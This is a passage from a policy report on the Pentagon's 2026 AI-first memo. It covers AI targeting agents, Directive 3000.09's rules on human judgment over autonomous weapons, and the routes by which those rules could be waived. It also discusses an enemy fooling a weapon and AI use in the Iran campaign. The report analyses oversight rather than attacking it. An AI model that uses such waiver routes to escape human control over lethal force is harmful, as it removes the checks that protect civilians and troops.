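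The strategies partly overlap. The 2023 strategy also called for faster "kill chains", and Hegseth described part of his own plan as "decision support". But an official following the earlier strategies would start with a human task and look for ways to improve it with AI, while Hegseth told officials to start with the AI, so they also have to design the human role.

### The kill chain and Agent Network

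The American military usually divides a kill chain into six steps: find a possible target, fix its location, track it, "target" it (choose a weapon and get approval), engage it, and assess the damage. The attack fails if any step fails.

AI can help with all six steps. It can spot a truck in drone video, propose an aircraft to attack it, or guide a missile that has lost radio contact. The decision to use force comes at the "target" step, but the person who makes it depends on what people or software found earlier.

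Hegseth's memo comes closest to discussing the use of force when it describes Agent Network, the project for AI agents in command systems. He wanted agents for work "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". "Execution" could mean that agents help staff carry out the steps in the kill chain, or that they carry out some steps themselves.

The Department of War gave the narrower interpretation when it launched Agent Network, saying in its release that the project "does not autonomously select or strike targets". The agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders. Cameron Stanley, the head of the CDAO, said the project keeps "human judgment at the center of every targeting decision". The department also promised rigorous testing and oversight throughout development and fielding.

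This is a clearer limit than anything in the memo, but an agent can influence a decision without making it. If an agent overlooks a clinic next to the target in all five options it offers a commander, the commander may approve a strike they would have rejected had they known about the clinic. The department could check how much judgment commanders exercise by recording how often they reject the agents' options. In exercises, it could also plant options with known mistakes and count how many the commanders catch.

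### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09. Then-Deputy Secretary Ashton Carter issued it in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service. Kathleen Hicks approved the current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), on 25 January 2023. Breaking Defense quoted an explanation at the time that it was "not a major policy change".

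The directive requires the military to design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not ban any type of weapon or require a person to approve every shot. An operator could exercise judgment by deciding where to activate a weapon, for how long, and against what kind of target, and then let the weapon choose individual targets within those limits.

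The directive distinguishes weapons by what they do after an operator activates them.

| Type of weapon | What it does after activation | Does it need senior review? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Semi-autonomous | Engages only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected | No |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | Selects and engages targets itself, but an operator can step in and stop it | Yes, except for some defensive or non-lethal uses against equipment |
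| Autonomous without such supervision | Selects and engages targets without further action by an operator | Yes, except for some non-lethal uses against equipment |

The defensive exceptions cover supervised weapons that protect bases, crewed ships and vehicles, or deployed drones. For example, a ship's gun could shoot down incoming missiles without a senior review. That exception covers only "materiel" targets, meaning equipment, so it would not allow the gun to fire automatically at enemy sailors.

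All other autonomous weapons need approval twice, before formal development and again before fielding. Development must be approved by the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer. For fielding, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. Emil Michael, who now holds the research and engineering post, therefore cannot approve a weapon alone and has no vote on fielding it.

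Before development, the three officials must check, among other things, that:

- the weapon will finish its attack within the time and area its operators intend, and will otherwise stop or ask for instructions
- the design and the plan for using it account for risks to people and objects that are not targets
- the developers have plans for realistic testing, including against an enemy who tries to fool the weapon
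- lawyers have completed a preliminary review

Before a weapon is fielded, they must check that it has been tested in realistic conditions, that its operators are adequately trained, and that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it behaves in unintended ways.

The Deputy Secretary can waive the senior reviews in cases of "urgent military need". The waiver provision does not cover the directive's separate rules on human judgment and testing, so a weapon that skipped the reviews would still have to be tested and designed to allow for human judgment.

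The Pentagon has described the policy as stricter than it is. In June 2026, NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quoted a defense official as saying that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop". The directive has no such rule, and it defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator". The official may have meant that a person always activates the weapon, but "in the loop" usually means that a person chooses or approves the target.

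### How much judgment is "appropriate"

The directive does not define "appropriate levels of human judgment". Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* reports that in 2016 American diplomats at the United Nations defended the omission as deliberate, because the right level depends on the situation. They had a point, since a ship's crew facing 30 missiles may have seconds to act, while a drone crew watching a house may have hours.

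But a flexible standard is hard to enforce. Just Security describes a brigade that sends a drone swarm to attack a particular formation of tanks that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. A commander has selected the formation, so the swarm seems to be semi-autonomous and to need no senior review. By the time it arrives, the tanks have scattered. If the drones then search the area for single tanks, they may attack some that were never part of the formation, and it is unclear whether the commander selected those.

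The same drone can also belong to different categories, depending on its settings and the orders its users follow. Anduril, an American defense company, has marketed its Altius drone as able to run a whole mission under an operator's supervision. The company's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still makes the final decision to attack. Under that procedure the drone is semi-autonomous, but a change in procedure could make it autonomous without any new hardware. The directive forbids commanders to make such a change without the required approval, but this safeguard relies on them recognizing that the change puts the drone in a different category.

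Just Security found no reports that the United States has deployed a fully autonomous offensive weapon, but also no direct statement from the Pentagon that it has not. Such weapons existed by the early 1990s, when Israel's Harpy drone could find and attack enemy radars on its own.

### Where the memo and the directive meet

Hegseth did not change the directive, but some of his orders, such as the 30-day rule for new models, will be hard to carry out while following it. If a new model changed an approved autonomous weapon's algorithms enough to take the weapon outside its earlier approval, the weapon would have to go through both senior reviews again. Even smaller changes require tests to confirm that critical safety features still work, though neither requirement would delay a new chatbot on an office computer.

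The Barrier Removal Board could waive these reviews. The memo's wording would let it waive any part of Directive 3000.09, because Congress did not write the directive. That includes the human judgment rule, which the directive's own waiver does not cover. Nothing suggests that the Board has tried this. A waiver from Michael's board would also bypass the two other officials who must approve a system before development, which would defeat the purpose of requiring three approvals.

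The CDAO's task of aligning AI guidance with the memo could also affect weapons, because the directive requires weapons that use AI to follow the AI Ethical Principles. But the under secretary for policy is responsible for the directive, so the CDAO cannot rewrite it alone.

### The update due in September 2026

In NSPM-11, President Trump ordered Hegseth to update the directive by 3 September 2026. Hegseth must then review it every year, which gives it a fixed revision cycle for the first time, as CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* points out. (CSIS, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, is a think tank in Washington.)

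It is unclear whether Hegseth has issued the update. The January 2023 version still seems to be the latest public one. The department cleared that version for public release, so it would normally release a replacement too, although the replacement could have a classified supplement. Without a new text, nobody outside the department can tell what Hegseth changed or plans to change.

Experts disagree about how much the Pentagon's definitions need to change. CSIS wants the Pentagon to treat the kill chain itself as a weapon system and to update its definition of lethal autonomous weapons to match. Just Security argues that the existing definitions mostly work but need more detail, especially on what counts as a "specific target group" and on AI agents that plan attacks.

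The directive excludes systems that are not weapons, so it probably does not cover software such as Agent Network that recommends targets to a commander. If the Pentagon adopted CSIS's approach, Agent Network might count as part of a semi-autonomous weapon, because a commander still selects each target. It would then have to meet the directive's standards for testing and clear displays, but would not need a senior review.

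Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, feared that a quick update would weaken the directive. On 12 June, a week after Trump's order, Gallego (2026) sent Hegseth six questions and asked for answers by 26 June. He asked how the new version would prevent friendly fire and protect civilians in countries that host American forces, and whether the department's Defense Autonomous Warfare Group had staff working on civilian harm. His most unusual concern was that an enemy might trick a hastily fielded weapon into killing civilians or allied troops so that the host country would expel American forces. When NOTUS spoke to him shortly afterwards, he had not received a reply.

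Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version at the Pentagon, told NOTUS he was less worried about the update because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. Commanders have good reason to avoid a drone that might attack the wrong side. They have less incentive to avoid errors that mainly harm foreign civilians, which is one reason Gallego asked about those errors separately.

### What Congress has done

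Congress has already made it harder to waive the directive quietly. Section 1061 of the defense act for 2026, *Notification of waivers under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, requires the Secretary to tell the congressional defense committees about any waiver within 30 days. The notice must explain the reason for the waiver, describe the weapon, and estimate how long the waiver will last. It must be unclassified but may have a classified annex. The requirement also applies to any directive that replaces 3000.09, so Hegseth cannot avoid it by issuing an update.

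The section does not let Congress block a waiver, and the military could use the weapon during the 30 days before notice is due. The section applies to waivers "under" the directive, so if the Barrier Removal Board granted a waiver under Hegseth's memo instead, department lawyers might argue that no notice was necessary. That argument would be weak, because Congress plainly wanted to know when the military sets these rules aside.

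The Senate Armed Services Committee went further in its draft of the next defense act, which it finished on 10 June 2026. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would:

- write the requirement for appropriate human judgment, and the existing review process, into law
- require weapons to let people supervise them, stop them and take manual control
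- require records of the data and logic that a weapon used to select its targets
- create a central record of failures, unintended behavior and near misses
- prohibit AI from deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon

The draft largely follows a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, but the committee's Republican majority accepted it. The committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons technology. It also left out Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to ban AI from choosing targets for nuclear weapons.

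The Arms Control Association sees the list of required features as an attempt to explain what "human judgment" means. NOTUS objects that the draft does not describe the judgment itself. Both are right, because a stop button and good records make judgment possible but do not determine how long a commander must spend on a target or what evidence they must see.

The bigger change would be legal, because the Barrier Removal Board cannot waive a statute and Hegseth could not weaken one by reissuing a directive. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, warned in comments to NOTUS that an AI policy can be out of date within six months, and Congress would be slower than the Pentagon to correct a bad definition. The committee partly avoided this problem by specifying what people must be able to do, such as stop a weapon, instead of naming particular technologies.

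The draft would also give more work to the Pentagon's operational test office, which would have to ensure that weapons work as expected against enemies who adapt. The Pentagon's budget request for the year would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, after Hegseth cut its staff in 2025.

The provisions have been stuck since July because of disputes over other subjects. CBS News' *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections* (2026) reports that Democrats blocked the Senate bill on 14 July. Lee (2026) notes in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* that House leaders planned to attach a disputed voting law to their version before sending it to the Senate. Neither version had become law by late November.

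### From Replicator to the Autonomous Warfare Command

The Pentagon was already trying to field autonomous weapons quickly under Biden. In August 2023 Hicks announced Replicator, a program to field thousands of cheap autonomous drones within two years to offset China's advantage in numbers. Bajak (2023) described immense technological and personnel challenges in *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy*, and expected the program to hasten decisions about which autonomous weapons to deploy. Hicks had reissued Directive 3000.09 seven months earlier, so she was pursuing both speed and formal review.

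Hegseth has been reorganizing the Pentagon as well as buying drones. In July 2026 he created a single manager for unmanned systems who reports directly to the Pentagon's leadership (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*). On 30 September he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that it will have "service-like authorities", meaning some of the powers the Army and Navy have to develop and buy their own equipment.

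Replicator was a purchasing drive with a deadline, whereas the new command is supposed to be permanent, with its own commander, funding and career paths for specialists in autonomous warfare. Hegseth said the lesson of Ukraine was that a military needs a system built to adapt, not that one type of drone wins wars. He wants operators, engineers and entrepreneurs to improve weapons together, close to the front.

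The command does not exist yet. A team called Project Agincourt, led by Owen West and Max Strasiser, has until 1 October 2027 to get it started. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes the team's orders of 30 November:

| Task | Due |
| --- | --- |
| Send guidance to the joint force and direct the services on careers in robotics | 4 December 2026 |
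| Consult Congress on the command's powers | 31 December 2026 |
| Send Trump a nominee for commander | 7 January 2027 |

A new combatant command needs Congress's approval. West and Strasiser wrote that if Congress does not act, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary", which could give the command some of its powers early. Congress may not need much persuading, since the Senate committee's June draft also called for a robotics and autonomous systems command.

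The January AI memo did not order the creation of this command, but both favor small teams and fast feedback. Directive 3000.09 could slow both. If a unit gives an autonomous drone new kinds of targets every few weeks, each substantial change could require two new rounds of senior approval. Hegseth could avoid these reviews by keeping a person in charge of selecting targets, or he could loosen them in the updated directive. The command's approved mission mentions cost, scale and adaptation but not human judgment, although its commander would have to follow the directive like any other.

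### AI in the Iran campaign

American forces used AI on a large scale in the 2026 war with Iran, which the Pentagon calls Operation Epic Fury. NOTUS relays reports that Claude helped to orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours. It does not specify what role Claude played in those attacks. That role could have been anything from suggesting targets to summarizing intelligence about targets that people had already chosen.

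NOTUS also does not identify who approved individual strikes. The defense official it quotes said that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions" and that responsibility rests with the operator and the chain of command. The statement describes the policy but not how much time or information the people who approved the strikes had.

A thousand attacks in a day average one every 86 seconds, though nobody had to decide that fast, because several teams can work at once and planners prepare many targets before a war begins. If an officer spent ten minutes on each target, reviewing all of them would take about 167 hours, or a full 24 hours of work for seven officers. At one minute per target, one officer could finish in about 17 hours. A person could have approved every strike at either pace, but only the slower pace leaves time to look beyond a summary.

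Early in the war, the United States mistakenly struck an Iranian girls' school. According to NOTUS, outdated data had reportedly labeled the school a military facility. The article does not establish that AI selected the school. If the label was the cause, human approval would not have prevented the strike unless someone checked the label against a newer source, such as a recent photograph.

The campaign is limited evidence about Hegseth's memo. It shows that a language model was already part of military operations in the year he called for an AI-first force, so he was speeding up an existing practice. The military's use of Claude and its work on AI for targeting both predate the memo, so the campaign cannot show that the memo made targeting faster or riskier. It also isn't a test of an AI-first redesign, because the available accounts don't reveal whether commanders had rebuilt their procedures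 or just added AI to old ones.

A former Army officer's experience in Afghanistan shows both the value and the limits of human judgment. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls leading a platoon of Rangers, an elite infantry force, in a long mountain battle in August 2009. Radio intercepts suggested that the enemy was approaching, and his snipers and machine gunners both reported movement. He authorized them to fire, but the target was wrong, and two Rangers were wounded. He immediately told his commander that the decision was his responsibility.

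Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there are few civilians and little clutter. He opposes them in close ground combat, where a child by the road might be playing, hiding or planting a bomb. He argues that AI calculates probabilities but cannot judge intentions, and that more data will not change that. He criticizes Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and others for treating such limitations as temporary.

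Ramos's own story complicates the argument, because he was a trained officer with good information and still made the wrong decision. AI is also improving quickly, so claims about what it can never do are a weak basis for a permanent rule. Accountability is a better reason to keep people in charge, because a weapon can't be held responsible for a decision as Ramos could, even if its error rate fell below his.

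Ramos also thinks AI might have prevented his mistake by comparing the sensor feeds and pointing out contradictions. An AI-first headquarters could use software that looks for evidence against a strike as well as for it. Hegseth's memo allows this, but he told the CDAO to measure speed, usage and mission impact. Strikes that software prevented are hard to count under any of those measures.

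## Has the department done what the memo ordered?

The Pentagon has carried out part of the January 2026 memo. By September, more than half of its workforce had used GenAI.mil, its website for commercial language models. But it reportedly missed the July deadline for the first demonstrations of the Pace-Setting Projects, and it is unclear whether offices met most of the other deadlines.

### The deadlines

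Hegseth did not ask offices to publish what they sent each other, so they could have met the deadlines marked "Unclear" in the table without the public knowing.

| Order | Due in 2026 | Status | Latest evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Choose at least three "fast-follow" projects per office | 8 February | Some under way, according to Stanley; unclear whether every office chose three | May |
| Appoint AI Integration Leads | 8 February | Unclear | None cited |
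| Send data catalogs to the CDAO | 8 February | Unclear | None cited |
| Give intelligence data parallel treatment | 8 February | Unclear, though Maven Smart System gained new sources of intercepted signals | May |
| Submit AI hiring plans and get a decision on them | 10 March and 9 April | Unclear | None cited |
| Set benchmarks for model objectivity | 9 April | Unclear, though related guidance for buyers followed | October |
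| Put the any-lawful-use clause into AI contracts | 8 July | Unclear for contracts as a whole | May |
| Hold first demonstrations of the Pace-Setting Projects | 9 July | Missed, according to Kane and Chaudhry | August |
| Make it possible to deploy new models within 30 days | No date | Unclear, but two new vendors took months to reach GenAI.mil | August |
| Set up the Barrier Removal Board | No date | Done, according to Kane and Chaudhry | August |
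| Bring existing AI policy into line with the memo | No date | Apparently unfinished | October |

The fast-follow order was easy to meet because Hegseth told offices to choose projects to "prioritize", which could include work they had already started. In May, Stanley told Congress that the CDAO was using the project format to help combatant commands with "their existing efforts". One example is a supply-planning tool that the Pacific command is developing. Extra money and engineers from the CDAO may speed up its development, but a list of fast-follow projects would not show how much new work the memo had started.

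### The July demonstrations

Kane and Chaudhry wrote on 18 August that the department had missed the deadline for initial demonstrations and had made no statements about the projects' status. They did not say which of the seven projects were late. The criticism cannot apply equally to all seven, since well over a million people were using one of them, GenAI.mil, by July.

Swarm Forge may also have met the deadline. CDAO's *Organization*, a web page with a short history of the office, says the project took new drone capabilities from development to use by trained operators in 90 days. It does not specify which drones or how well they worked.

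The complaint about missing statements is slightly too strong. Stanley had described most of the projects to Congress in May, and the department announced Agent Network in late June. Both statements mainly covered aims and partners, though, and in September the CDAO home page still gave each project's purpose but not its progress. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has answered Kane and Chaudhry directly.

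Officials also use the word "launched" loosely. Stanley told Congress on 14 May that the CDAO had launched all seven projects, but the department did not announce the launch of Agent Network until more than a month later. The table lists more specific signs of activity.

| Project | Activity | Date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Swarm Forge | Live drone attack on inflatable tanks; 25 companies chosen for a second event | January; June |
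| Agent Network | Public launch with three combatant commands | June |
| Ender's Foundry | Work with DARPA, using data from live exercises | May |
| Open Arsenal | Four-day software event with the Navy | June |
| Project Grant | Pacific command named as a co-leader | May |
| GenAI.mil | About 1.7 million users; models from three companies | September |
| Enterprise Agents | Same software event as Open Arsenal | June |

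Swarm Forge has the most visible record. *Agent Network*, an article from the Potomac Officers Club, a networking group for defense contractors, reports that troops at Camp Blanding in Florida sent four small drones, some carrying explosives, toward a column of inflatable tanks in January. Officials called it the "first-ever kinetic drone swarm on U.S. soil", with "kinetic" meaning that it used physical force. The swarm was small, and its targets could not shoot back. The date also suggests that preparations began before Hegseth signed the memo.

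The CDAO planned a larger event, Crucible 2, at the same base in June. Jamison (2026) reports in *DOW CDAO Selects 25 Companies for Crucible 2 Swarm Forge Initiative* that the 25 companies it chose include Anduril, Lockheed Martin and the drone maker AeroVironment. The list shows that companies are interested, but to judge the project's military value, outsiders would need to know how many drones found their targets and what happened when someone tried to stop them.

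Agent Network had little chance of showing a finished product by 9 July because it had launched publicly only about two weeks earlier. The CDAO plans to build a framework for the agents first, then deploy the first targeting agents "within the first year". A delay could be a good sign if the Department of War is using the time for the testing it promised.

There is less evidence on the two intelligence projects, Open Arsenal and Project Grant. The CDAO and the Navy invited troops and technology companies to San Diego from 16 to 19 June to build working software in support of projects like Open Arsenal and Enterprise Agents. Hegseth wanted Open Arsenal to turn intelligence into weapons within hours, and a prototype built in four days could be useful but would not by itself show that the department can do that. Stanley added little about Project Grant beyond the Pacific command's role.

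### Who uses GenAI.mil

The Pentagon launched GenAI.mil suddenly on 9 December 2025. Fortune (2026) reports that staff saw a pop-up with a link and the words "I want YOU to use AI", and that a senior Army official's office wondered whether hackers had sent it.

Use grew quickly anyway. The Department of War's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership* reported more than one million unique users after two months. Stanley put the total at 1.2 million in May, and the CDAO put it at more than 1.6 million in June. On 22 September James Mazol, Emil Michael's deputy, said it was 1.7 million out of three million personnel, or 57%. He said about half a million of them seemed to use generative AI "pretty much every day", according to Harper (2026) in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*.

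Other official figures are inconsistent. On 12 June, Michael said that 1.5 million people were using AI "every day" (quoted in DefenseScoop, 2026). That month, the CDAO counted "tens of millions" of prompts in the site's first six months. If 1.5 million people each entered one prompt a day, they would enter 100 million prompts in less than ten weeks. Michael was probably counting everyone who had tried the site.

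Two days after Mazol spoke, Graham (2026) reported in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* that a top official had claimed more users for a single week than Mazol had given for the whole period since launch. The two figures cannot both be right if users were counted the same way. One might include contractors that the other leaves out, or might count a person twice for using two models.

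Even the number of people in the department who had used AI before GenAI.mil is uncertain. Michael and Mazol both put it at about 80,000, but Michael dated the figure to December 2025 and Mazol to the start of Trump's second term, almost a year earlier.

### What the figures show about military value

The numbers show demand. Half a million people probably would not use a tool almost every day if it never helped them, and earlier in-house models attracted far fewer users. But the department also promoted the site heavily, and all five of its military services made it their preferred AI platform. Some people may have logged in once because a manager told them to.

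The average user entered few prompts in the early months. When the site reached one million users, the CDAO had counted nearly 40 million prompts, or about 40 per user, which a regular chatbot user can type in a day.

Most of the uses officials describe are office work. The Department of War's *Launch of Agent Designer*, which announced a tool for building agents without code, gives examples such as drafting reports after an operation and analyzing financial data. This work matters to a military with millions of staff, but it is far from the "lethality" Hegseth wanted. Stanley also mentioned agents that answer questions about the law of armed conflict, where a wrong answer could do more harm than a badly written report.

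Counts of agents have the same weakness as counts of users. An unnamed official told Breaking Defense that military and civilian staff created more than 100,000 agents in the five weeks after Agent Designer became available, according to Potomac Officers Club. In May, Stanley put the number of "deployed" agents at over 60,000. The two figures may measure different things, since many people build an agent to see how it works and never open it again.

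The CDAO claims staff have cut many tasks "from months to days". The department could check this by timing the same task with and without AI, including time spent correcting mistakes, and counting the mistakes in both versions. It could also compare trained and untrained users. By May it had trained more than 30,000 people, about one user in 40.

If usage helps decide funding, as Hegseth wants, cost also becomes a problem, because every prompt takes computing power. In September, Stanley said that the spread of AI into everything "scares me, mainly because of capacity". He wants the department to choose models of the right size for each job. An office that followed his advice might get more value from fewer prompts to a small, cheap model, yet look worse if the department only counted prompts.

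### How quickly new models have arrived

For almost nine months, Google's Gemini was the only commercial model on the site. At the December launch, officials said that Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok would soon follow. The Pentagon dropped Claude after its dispute with Anthropic. ChatGPT and Grok arrived on 31 August, according to Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*.

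That was 234 days after Hegseth signed the memo and 203 days after OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) announced the deployment on 9 February.

The 30-day rule counts from a model's public release, not from a deal with its maker, so the wait does not prove that the department broke it. The Pentagon could have met the target for the version that arrived on 31 August if OpenAI had released it earlier that month, even though staff had gone without any ChatGPT for the previous half year. Updates should also be quicker than a first installation, since the company will already have a contract and an approved system. A better test would compare the public release date of every version on the site with the date staff could first use it.

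The versions of ChatGPT and Grok that arrived in August are only for sensitive but unclassified data. In September, Mazol still spoke of spreading frontier models to the secret and top-secret networks as something the department was "going to" do.

The military had already used Claude in the Iran war, and the Pentagon cleared more vendors for classified networks in May. But clearing a company only permits the department to use its models there. Staff still need a working connection, enough computing power and a reason to use the model with secret data.

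### Whether the old causes of delay remain

Work on the earlier strategies and on Responsible AI also ran late. GAO's audits point to three problems more basic than these delays, and the memo does little about any of them.

GAO found in 2023 that the department lacked common guidance on buying AI. Hegseth added some requirements for buyers, such as fast delivery and replaceable parts, but did not explain how a program manager should write a contract for software that changes every few weeks.

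Second, the department did not know who its AI workers were. GAO reported in December 2023 that the department had not assigned responsibility for finishing its definition of this workforce or set a timeline. It therefore could not fully assess the skills it had or forecast those it would need. Besides labeling the relevant jobs, the department planned to finish related guidance by March 2027, but as of September 2025 it had given GAO no update. Hegseth's order for hiring plans does not solve this problem. A component can ask for 50 engineers, but without common job labels the Pentagon cannot tell whether another office already employs people with the same skills.

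Third, the department does not systematically record what it learns from buying AI. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) examined 13 purchases at four federal agencies, including four at the Pentagon. None of the agencies required officials to collect lessons about, for example, contract terms on testing or data ownership. The Pentagon agreed to change its policy. Until it does, one office may spend months negotiating a clause that another has already found useless. This could be a bigger handicap under Hegseth's approach, which relies on many small teams learning quickly from failure.

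Courtney found similar gaps inside the military services. The paper, which the Naval Postgraduate School published in April 2026, compares how the Army, Navy and Air Force buy AI with what the memo and the 2026 defense act require. It concludes that both set deadlines from the top without telling program managers how to meet them. Each service has useful methods that the others have not adopted:

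- The Navy has its own software factory and experiments quickly with unmanned boats, but it designed these efforts for war at sea.
- The Air Force has the most structured guide to buying AI, but the guide is optional and offices use it inconsistently.
- The Army knows how to fit AI into its vehicles and aircraft, but separate program offices may develop incompatible versions of the same tool.

The CDAO's power to release data removes part of one obstacle. But the Army would also need data from its own operations to retrain a Navy model, and the two services may label their data differently, in which case testers would have to convert the files before checking the model. The Navy has since published an "AI-first" strategy that includes standardizing data, but a standard that only the Navy uses would not solve this problem.

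Courtney also considers the Barrier Removal Board too reactive, because it deals with obstacles one at a time after they appear. Courtney wrote less than four months after the memo, too early to measure its effects, but the memo's text leaves these gaps.

Hegseth addressed some older weaknesses by giving each project one leader and monthly reviews. But these changes mostly help the selected projects. An ordinary program office has the same staff, contracts and approval process as before.

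### What the memo caused

Much of the progress since January comes from work that began before the memo. The Pentagon had already launched GenAI.mil, which gained its first million users within two months of opening and another 700,000 over the next seven months. The memo may have encouraged managers to promote the site, but the number of users grew fastest just after the launch.

The growth of Maven Smart System is also hard to attribute to the memo. Stanley told Congress that its number of users had quadrupled and that the data its AI handled each day had increased eightfold. He presented the Iran war as proof that the approach behind the strategy works. But the war gave commanders an urgent reason to use Maven regardless of what Hegseth had written, and the Pentagon had already spent years developing it.

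Contracting also began to speed up before the memo. Stanley said that since Trump's AI Action Plan in July 2025, the CDAO had cut the time to award one flexible type of agreement "from years to as little as 45 days". Andrew Mapes, Stanley's deputy, said the office's move under Michael let it concentrate on delivering tools, partly because it no longer has to run its own business office (Federal News Network). Feinberg ordered that move five months before the memo.

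If Swarm Forge fields drones quickly, funding may be as much a cause as the project format. Congress provided billions of dollars for unmanned systems in the 2025 tax and spending law. The memo directed some of this money toward faster AI adoption, so the effects of the funding and the format are hard to separate.

Later AI projects do not necessarily come from the memo either. For example, Lawrence reports that Feinberg issued a separate memo to order the October pilot on classifying documents, which uses a tool the Air Force developed.

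The memo's clearest effects are the common format for the seven Pace-Setting Projects, the extra support for similar work at the combatant commands, and the pressure on AI companies over their usage policies. To show that the format itself speeds up work, the department could compare these projects with similar programs that had as much money but kept the old process.

### What outsiders cannot see

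Some of the missing evidence is secret for good reason. An enemy could use the results of a drone test to find the swarm's weaknesses, and Project Grant would be less useful if rivals knew how the Pentagon interpreted their reactions. Outsiders also cannot follow the initiatives in the memo's classified annex.

The Pentagon's list of AI activities is classified too. According to GAO, most federal agencies must publish an inventory of how they use AI, but the Pentagon does not have to. GAO's auditors had to choose their four Pentagon cases from the classified list of more than 200 activities.

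But secrecy does not explain all the gaps. Without revealing anything about a weapon, the Pentagon could publish how many components submitted hiring plans, how long each unclassified model took to reach GenAI.mil, and how it counts a user. It could also report whether each project held its July demonstration and keep the results secret. Stanley offered to brief the House subcommittee on each project in greater detail, so Congress can already ask for more.
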